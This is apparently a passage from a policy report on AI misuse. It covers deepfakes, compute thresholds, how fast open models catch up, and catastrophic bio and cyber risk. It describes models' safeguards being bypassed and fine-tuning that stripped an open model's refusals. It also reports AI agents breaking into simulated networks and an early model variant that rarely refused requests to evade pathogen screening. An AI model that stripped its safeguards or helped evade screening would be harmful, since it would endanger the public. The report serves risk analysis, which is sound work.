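The rank column has a clearer pattern. In most rows where the model is known, people used one that was good enough for the job but not the best available. The main exceptions are the Taylor Swift images and the robocall, which were both made with hosted products already on public sale or free to use.

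The row on AI CSAM is less certain than some summaries suggest. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), led by Yoshua Bengio, says modified open image models are the most common tools for making this material. The IWF's evidence supports this claim for committed offenders on forums, but not for pupils who use nudify apps.

It is often hard to tell which safeguards an open model has, because developers publish so little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) checked the technical reports of popular open models for five kinds of safety technique. The reports for LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.AI's GLM-4.5 and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion mentioned none of them. A developer may have used a technique without reporting it, so an omission is only weak evidence that the safeguard is missing.

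### How much computing the models took

Regulators can use compute thresholds to choose which developers to watch. Readers can use published figures to check whether some of the models in the table would have met those thresholds.

One of two common ways to estimate a language model's training compute is to multiply its number of parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text) and then by six, which is roughly the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. GPT-J has about 6.05 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 402 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 6.05 × 10^9 × 4.02 × 10^11, or 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

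The other method estimates compute from chip time and chip speed. Stable Diffusion 1's model card gives 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Real training runs achieve only part of that, and 30% is a reasonable assumption. Multiplying 150,000 hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, the chip's top speed and 0.3 gives about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Kapoor and colleagues cite 3.3 million A100 GPU hours for training Meta's Llama 2 models, which they estimate cost about $6 million at $1.80 an hour. One of the criminal chatbots of 2023 ran on a modified version of Llama 2.

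There is no published training compute figure for ElevenLabs' original voice model, but the company's funding suggests a rough upper limit. The $2 million it announced at launch would have bought about 1.1 million A100 hours at $1.80 an hour. The company probably used far less, since it also had to pay its staff, although any free or discounted computing would have added to the total.

| Model | Basis of the estimate | Training compute, FLOP | Times below 10^25 | Times below 10^26 |
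|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Parameters and tokens | 1.5 × 10^22 | About 700 | About 7,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Chip hours, 30% of top speed | 5 × 10^22 | About 200 | About 2,000 |
| ElevenLabs' first public model | $2 million of chip time, 30% of top speed | At most about 4 × 10^23 | At least 27 | At least 270 |
| Llama 2, all sizes together | Chip hours, 30% of top speed | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 9 | About 90 |

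The 30% figure is a guess, but it hardly matters for Stable Diffusion. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 60 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and almost 600 times below California's.

Wan 2.1's training compute is harder to estimate because Alibaba doesn't seem to have published its chip hours. The largest version has 14 billion parameters. By the six-operations rule, it would have needed about 120 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^25 FLOP, around 60 times as many as Meta used for Llama 2. Wan is therefore unlikely to have crossed the threshold. However, the rule works less well for video because it ignores the extra computation needed to compare every part of a long clip with every other part.

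The models behind much of the image abuse therefore fall far below both thresholds. On the estimate above, Stable Diffusion 1 also falls below 10^23 FLOP, the point at which the European Commission generally starts to treat an image generator as a general-purpose model. Custom models take far less compute. Hawkins and colleagues put the time needed to make a model of a real person at about 15 minutes on a good consumer graphics card. At 10^14 operations a second, that is about 10^17 FLOP, or two millionths of the compute used to train Stable Diffusion.

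Anthropic doesn't publish the training compute of the Claude models in the intrusion cases, but it almost certainly exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold could therefore cover the developer whose models appear most often in serious computer crime but miss the developers of models used for sexual deepfakes. Lowering the EU's threshold 200-fold would cover Stable Diffusion, but also many models that nobody has used to hurt anyone.

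### Openness, safeguards, cost or reach

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in too many ways for comparing them to show which feature matters most. Other comparisons involve fewer differences.

Stable Diffusion 2 was as open and as free as version 1, but its training data was filtered. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images from each version using three words for nudity. They got at least 179,345 results for version 1, 128 for version 2 and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Sexual use fell with the filtered version and returned with SDXL, which apparently lacked the filter. The fall and return together are better evidence that filtering reduced sexual use than the fall alone would be, because a general loss of interest in making such images can't explain the return.

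Besides the filter, version 2 also had a new text encoder, which turns a written prompt into numbers that guide the image (Willison, 2022). Many prompts that used to work stopped working. According to Fortune (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed the loss of nudity to the cleaned data and the trouble with celebrities and artists' styles to the way the tool encoded data. A sexual deepfake of a celebrity needs both nudity and a likeness, so the filter and the encoder each made version 2 worse at producing one.

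It is also uncertain whether the filter prevented much abuse, since people could still make the same pictures with version 1. The Decoder reports that Mostaque answered critics by pointing out that users could fine-tune version 2 on sexual pictures. The filter might have done more good if Stability AI had applied it to version 1, when people had no unfiltered model of similar quality to use instead.

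The surge in Grok's case after X added the one-click edit button seems to have come mainly from how easily people could find and use the tool, since xAI had no obvious reason to replace the model or weaken its filters that week.

There was little warning in the earlier record. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit in November 2025, Grok Imagine's share of the sexual discussion was only 0.58 times its share of the rest, compared with 1.39 times for Wan. Judged by that ratio, people used Grok mostly for purposes other than sexual content.

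Grok produced fewer sexualised pictures after xAI tightened its filters, which suggests that safeguards caused most of the drop. Cost played a smaller part, since a subscription fee alone wouldn't explain why the remaining pictures became less sexual. A small charge is a weak barrier in other cases too, such as the Biden robocall, which Paul Carpenter paid a dollar to make.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives evidence that safeguards matter. It describes tests that scored models' answers by how much practical help they would give someone who wanted to misuse them. 88.5% of the answers scored low. Only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open models whose safeguards had been weakened or removed. UK AISI concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk of misuse. However,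 the tests only measure what models will answer, and they can't fully separate the effect of openness from that of weak safeguards, because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model.

These comparisons suggest that weak control over a good-enough model explains more of the harm than openness alone. Publishing a model's weights is the surest way to lose control of it, and the loss is permanent. A poorly controlled model's reach affects how many people misuse it. The effect of price is hard to assess because nearly all these tools were cheap.

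Two groups don't fit this account so well. Offenders on the dark web forums mostly avoided Grok despite its weak filters, because they cared more about monitoring than about refusals. Many attackers chose Claude despite its safeguards, because their tasks were harder and so depended more on the model's capability. Capability matters less for removing clothes from a photograph, which has not been a hard task for some time.

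### What a model adds to existing tools

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for judging the marginal risk of open models. An analyst first specifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes how much of that harm already happens without open models and what defences exist against it. Next, the analyst presents evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

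When they applied this framework to seven studies of the dangers of open models, they found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. They say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't establish an increased risk by itself.

The researchers reached very different conclusions about their own two examples. People could already make sexual images of adults with Photoshop and older programs, including a Telegram bot used to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models still added considerable risk, because users could fine-tune them on a particular person and pass the result to people with no skill. The researchers judged the added risk to be low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with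 open ones.

That judgement on computer crime dates from February 2024, and the researchers expected such assessments to change as models improved. Attackers have since used DeepSeek's models to look for vulnerable systems, although in the clearest case the agent failed to break in. The best open models are now four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

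How much risk a model adds depends heavily on what the analyst compares it with. Stable Diffusion added a great deal compared with Photoshop, while SDXL, a year later, added much less compared with Stable Diffusion. Any developer can defend a release by saying that a similar model is already out, and the next developer can then point to that release. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If each release raised the risk by 5% over the one before, fifteen releases would double it, though each increase would look minor. The report's remedy is to decide in advance how much total risk is tolerable and to measure each release against that limit.

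Kamachee and colleagues argue for taking down harmful models, and they extend this argument to safeguards on new models. They consider these safeguards worthwhile even when an unguarded model has already been released, because a well-filtered new model at least doesn't let people make higher-quality sexual deepfakes than they already can.

Another objection is that a tool with many users can cause a lot of extra harm even if it gives each of them very little they couldn't have found elsewhere. If an image editor has 50 million users and one in a thousand uses it to make a sexual picture of someone they would otherwise have left alone, that is 50,000 more victims, assuming one victim each. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers could easily miss a one-in-a-thousand effect. Marchal and colleagues found that most reported misuse relied on accessible tools and long-standing tactics, which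 is what one would expect if much of the harm came from making misuse slightly easier.

This is a stronger objection to studies that measure the help each user gets than to the framework itself. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as an increase in risk to society, so a full analysis would already have to multiply the effect on each user by the number of users and exclude people who only switched tools. For Grok, it would need to estimate how many of the users who undressed strangers in images in January would otherwise have gone to a nudify site. Nobody has measured this, but it is hard to believe that most of these users would have, since the sites had been available for years before Grok's surge.

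## How fast a frontier capability becomes cheap and open

The harm a model adds depends partly on how soon someone else would have offered the same ability. In realistic image generation, Stable Diffusion followed DALL-E 2 by only four months. How quickly other abilities spread depends on how much they cost to build and who is willing to publish them.

### Why the largest developers get there first

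Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this process. A developer spends an amount of money, i, on computing. A function f_h, which depends on the price of chips, turns the money into a number of operations. A second function, f_a, which depends on how good the training methods are, turns those operations into performance, p:

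p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in practice, such as writing working code. Performance rises smoothly with spending, but a capability can appear suddenly once performance passes a certain level.

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit too, so they can stay ahead while everyone else improves.

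If a dangerous capability requires performance that nobody can yet afford, the developer with the largest budget reaches it first, a mid-sized company some years later, and perhaps an individual later still. By then the first developer has newer capabilities that the others lack. It may not know about all of them, because without careful testing some capabilities are discovered only after release.

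There are exceptions, such as specialised models that can be risky despite taking little computing power to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Leaders also lose their advantage when extra performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, which left little room to do better. Tools for undressing people in photographs may also have little useful room to improve, which would help explain why people were still using SDXL in 2026.

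### From $100 million to $1 million

Pilz and colleagues cite two examples of falling training costs. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

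Separate figures for chips and methods give a similar rate. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a 1.4-fold increase per year. The computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold decrease per year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching a given accuracy fell about 3.6-fold a year.

If the cost of a level falls k-fold each year, a level that first cost C will cost C/k^t after t years. Setting this equal to a budget B gives the delay:

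t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At that upper figure, C/B is 100 for a developer with $1 million. If training costs fall threefold a year, the delay is ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If they fall tenfold a year, it is 2 years.

| Budget | Delay if costs fall 3-fold a year | Delay if costs fall 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
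| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years |

The delay grows as the leading developers spend more. If the cost of matching a given model falls threefold a year, a developer with $1 million would have waited about 1.4 years to match GPT-3, compared with 4.2 years for GPT-4. A developer whose own budget is growing would match them sooner.

When the first model with a capability is cheap to train, an open version may follow with almost no delay. At $1.80 an hour for each chip, training Stable Diffusion would have cost about $270,000. A start-up can afford that, so it can train such a model as soon as it knows how to build one.

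### Ways around the wait

Most people who misuse AI never train a large model. They can use a developer's hosted service from the day it launches, if they can get past its safeguards.

They can also wait for another developer to publish a similar model. Nobody else then has to pay to train one, so the wait depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish. If the cost of training a model to a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer with $30 million can match a $100 million model about 1.1 years after it was trained.

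Open models have sometimes caught up much faster than that. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 148 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and that GPT-5 took about eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At the rate of improvement that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, better methods would have taken about 2.6 years to make up for an elevenfold difference in computation.

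Training methods for language models may improve faster than those for image recognition, or the estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong. Either way, Kimi K2.5 seems to have roughly matched a recent frontier model while staying below the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

Some developers save money through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers to many questions and training a weaker model to imitate them. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 teaching a small Meta model to follow instructions this way, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, was far weaker than the best models of its time. A distilled model may also be weak at tasks that the questions didn't cover. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 was much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software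 flaws.

A developer can also improve a model without training a new base model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes the Chinese company Z.ai as saying that its open model GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes all the gains to post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a base model. It announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Others with enough skill and money can do similar post-training on published weights.

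Theft could remove the delay altogether. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or major terrorist groups may try to steal the weights of highly capable models. A company can cancel the login details and API keys that thieves took in the known misuse cases, but it could not cancel a stolen copy of the weights.

### Measured gaps between closed and open models

Researchers measure the delay with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They find the date when a closed model first scored about as well as a given open model. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

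Other studies measured skill at computer attacks separately. AISI did so in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, CAISI, did so in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also tested general ability. Epoch AI's cyber estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Date (2026) | Ability | Delay |
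|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | September | Completing long tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days |
| AISI | July | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July | Attacks on a simulated network | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | About 4 months |
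| Barry | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These delays all fall between three and seven months, but they depend on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. An open model could therefore count as caught up with a slightly lower score. Requiring a higher score lengthens the average delay from four months to six.

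The delay also depends on when it is measured. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open model, but by then it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind in cyber capabilities, and its figure has since fallen. But Epoch AI's figure for general capabilities has risen slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

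A delay of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI tested how well models could build exploits for known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

Mythos Preview's leap in capability, which Anthropic announced in April, has been an important test of how quickly open models follow. Five months later, in September, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.3,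 as dangerous, but CAISI also rated it the most capable open model for cyber tasks.

There seems to be no comparable delay for biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than the American models did. However, CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures willingness to answer, not skill. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

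### The falling price of use

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a model, not of training one, so 13 can't be used as the value of k in the calculation for GPT-4. A model can be very cheap to run even if it was very expensive to train.

The rate also varies a lot between tasks. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

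The price of using a model determines how many attempts someone can afford. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. If that price also fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $77 after one year and $6 after two. But nobody has shown that the cost of building exploits falls as fast as the cost of answering benchmark questions.

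Open models are often cheaper to use than closed ones, but the cheapest may also be much weaker. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On average, though, DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that is cheaper than Opus and was already behind the frontier when it came out.

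### When benchmarks make open models look closer than they are

Open models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts their lag behind the frontier at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, and test questions sometimes end up in training data.

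CAISI found signs of the same problem with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

The delay can disappear when measured on a single benchmark. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Barry estimates a delay of six to seven months for the same model, using Epoch AI's broader cyber index.

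A model that can do something once may not do it reliably. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that runs CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate were 10%, someone making ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. That may be enough for an attacker with many possible victims, but on a defended network each failure could set off an alarm.

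Many people can't run the best open models on their own computers. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. An offender who uses only his own machine may therefore have to wait several months longer for the same capability than one who rents a server.

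Even a capable model does only part of the work in many crimes. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website. A few weeks earlier he had argued that, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of change. By the end of October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, he still largely held that view but was "nervous about it".

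### When open models are closer than benchmarks suggest

Testers may also underestimate open models. AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the ones it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Fine-tuning and better tools can also improve an open model beyond its first scores.

Safeguards can shorten the practical delay much more. CAISI's comparison of cyber abilities tested several leading closed models with their external safeguards switched off, but criminals usually get the guarded versions. If a company guards a capability as well as Anthropic seems to have guarded its Fable and Mythos models, the first version criminals can use may be an open model released months later, even if it is less capable than the original.

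## Whether the pattern would hold for catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using AI to cause mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. Governments and developers worry mainly about two kinds. In one, someone uses a model to help make and release a dangerous pathogen. In the other, attackers use AI agents to disable many computer systems at once, such as those that run hospitals, water supplies or power grids. The deepfakes, frauds and data thefts of the past few years did far less harm than either of these would.

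Past harm came largely from cheap or weakly guarded models. Catastrophic harm may well come from them too, but the record of past misuse can't establish this alone, because weapons differ from fake nudes in ways that affect which models people would use, and when.

### One event, few attackers and a higher bar

The harm from deepfakes adds up over many thousands of cases, so a filter that stops 95% of them prevents most of it, but a filter that stops 95% of attempts to start an epidemic may still let through one that succeeds. The lack of an AI-assisted catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of one had been 5% in every year since the end of 2022, there would still have been an 81% chance of getting through four years without one.

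Far fewer people want to kill thousands of strangers than want a nude picture of a classmate, and most of those who do couldn't carry it out. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Giving a capability to ten times as many people therefore won't produce ten times as many attackers, though misuse of an undressing app might grow in that proportion.

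The few who remain would have strong reasons to hide, though. Offenders on child abuse forums mostly avoided Grok despite its weak filters, because they feared that xAI would identify them. Their behavior supports the inference that someone planning a mass murder, who has even more to fear from a company's logs, might wait for a model that runs on a private machine.

Capability gives less reason to expect the pattern to hold. People in the known cases mostly used a model that was good enough for the job, but perhaps only the newest models are good enough to help with a weapon. Attackers with the same habit would then use a frontier service at first, and open models only once those had caught up. The hackers who went to such trouble to use Claude already fit this description.

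Developers also guard biology far more strictly than anyone guarded images or voices. ElevenLabs opened its voice cloner to the public with almost no checks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields.

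Strict filters also block honest biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks on an earlier version, Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Dangerous requests may not get through more often, since most of the blocked requests may have been harmless, but the change shows that commercial pressure pushes toward looser safeguards.

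The closest parallel among the known cases is DALL-E 2. OpenAI guarded it well, but an open rival followed within months. If biology goes the same way, most of the danger will come from the later, open models, partly because the early developers were careful.

### A comparison with invented numbers

How much the early and late periods each matter depends on a few unknown quantities. The numbers below are invented to show how those quantities interact.

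Suppose 20 people want to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each would have a 10% chance of succeeding in any year with unrestricted use of a capable enough model. For the first nine months, only a frontier service has the capability, and its safeguards reduce the risk by 95%. After that, an open model with the same capability is available for three years.

| | Guarded frontier service | Frontier service without safeguards | Open access |
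|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 9 months | 3 years |
| Share that gets through | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected attacks | 0.075 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one attack | 7% | 78% | 99.8% |

The expected number for the guarded service is 20 × 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.05, or 0.075. For open access it is 20 × 0.1 × 3, or 6. (The last row assumes that attacks happen independently and at a steady rate.)

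Society also has defences outside the model, such as checking orders for dangerous materials and patching software. Those defences would have to stop 98.75% of the 6 attacks expected in the open period to bring the number down to 0.075. If the frontier service had no safeguards, the expected number of attacks in the first period would be 1.5, and the defences would need to stop only 75% of the later attacks to match it.

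That lower percentage is no comfort. It falls only because the first nine months have become twenty times as dangerous.

The number of attackers and their chance of success cancel out of these percentages. If a share s of the danger gets through in a first period of length T₁, and the open period lasts T₂, the defences must stop

1 − s × T₁ / T₂

for the two periods to do equal harm. This makes the comparison less speculative than it might seem, since nobody has to guess how many would-be terrorists there are. It does depend heavily on s. With s at 50%, roughly the success rate that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives for sophisticated attackers with ten attempts, the first period produces 0.75 attacks and the required figure is 87.5%. A company can ban an account before its tenth attempt, but a patient attacker can open another.

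The table doesn't show the benefit of delay. Each month the capability stays behind working safeguards, instead of being open, prevents about 0.16 expected attacks (2 a year, less the 5% that get through, divided by 12).

The example also assumes that the same 20 people try equally hard in both periods. If they prefer to wait for a model that nobody monitors, the first period is safer than it appears in the table and the second is more dangerous. On the other hand, it might take a skilled user to get as much out of the open model, and defenders may have learned something in nine months.

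### Breaking into a network with no planted way in

Whether any of this is close depends on what models can do now. Their ability to carry out computer attacks has changed a great deal within a year. The UK's AISI tests models on ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help.

| Network | How well defended | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly, with a planted route in | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
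| The Last Ones | Weakly, with a planted route in | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Mythos Preview figures come from a later version of the model than the one AISI first tested. AISI points out that a developer can noticeably improve a model's abilities between releases, which is a problem for any rule that takes effect only when a new model comes out.

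The Zero Energy results date from December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, which would still be very high.

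AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours, but it might not have, given how long ordinary thieves go undetected.

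Results on real software are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared how well GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol found unknown flaws in real products. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from Sol's 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

In August, before it released the first Astra model, OpenAI had already concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support that rating for both models.

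None of these tests measures a catastrophe. Breaking into one company's network is much easier than shutting down a country's hospitals, which would take many successful intrusions, knowledge of specialised equipment and a way to do lasting damage before anyone restored the systems. But at a median price of $168, cost would no longer do much to limit repeated attempts.

### What developers report about biology

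Developers can't directly test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, because the full test would be a crime. They use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems that specialists find hard, and make a judgement from the results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, defines two levels of chemical and biological capability. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2.

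CB-1 is the more relevant level here because it concerns people who might otherwise have been stopped by a lack of knowledge. It is still a judgement about help, and doesn't mean such a person would succeed. Aum's scientists had more than a basic technical background.

The non-profit SecureBio tested a newer model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Biological capability apparently had not jumped the way cyber capability had.

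More worryingly, when SecureBio tested an early variant with OpenAI's separate filters off, the model rarely refused requests for help evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers run on orders for genetic material. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Variants with all the public safeguards had refused throughout.

This is how layered safeguards should work, since the filters compensated for a fault in the refusals until outsiders found the fault. An open model with the same fault would have had no second safeguard to compensate for it, and its developer could not have repaired the copies already in use.

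Benchmarks may also be getting worse at measuring the risk of catastrophic misuse. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes newer tests of research skill. In one, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. A model that did well on these tests could be very useful in medicine, and the tests alone wouldn't show how much it would help a novice make a weapon.

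### Training an open model to be dangerous

Before releasing the open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how capable an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it for biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and for computer attacks, using 264 practice challenges.

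| | Biology | Computer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Substantial on many tests, partly because refusals disappeared | Slight, and within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the rest; similar on SecureBio's tests | Worse on every test where either model scored |
| Main remaining weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures, where experts did better | Poor use of time and tools, and giving up too soon |

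In the simulated networks, both the fine-tuned model and o3 failed every time unless the researchers gave them hints. Sixteen months later an OpenAI model broke into a much better defended network in every run. The tests differ, but the 2025 results are no reason to feel reassured about the models of 2026.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned version fell short of "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. This second argument concerns marginal risk, but Wallace and colleagues recognized that a series of small increases can add up, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

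The study was a serious attempt, but its limits make its estimate of the worst case too low. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and a small set of training examples, and did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered from the training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so those models' worst case may be closer to that of gpt-oss than the scores suggest, or may exceed it.

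There seems to be no comparable public study of an open model from 2026. The existing tests use the models more or less as published. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

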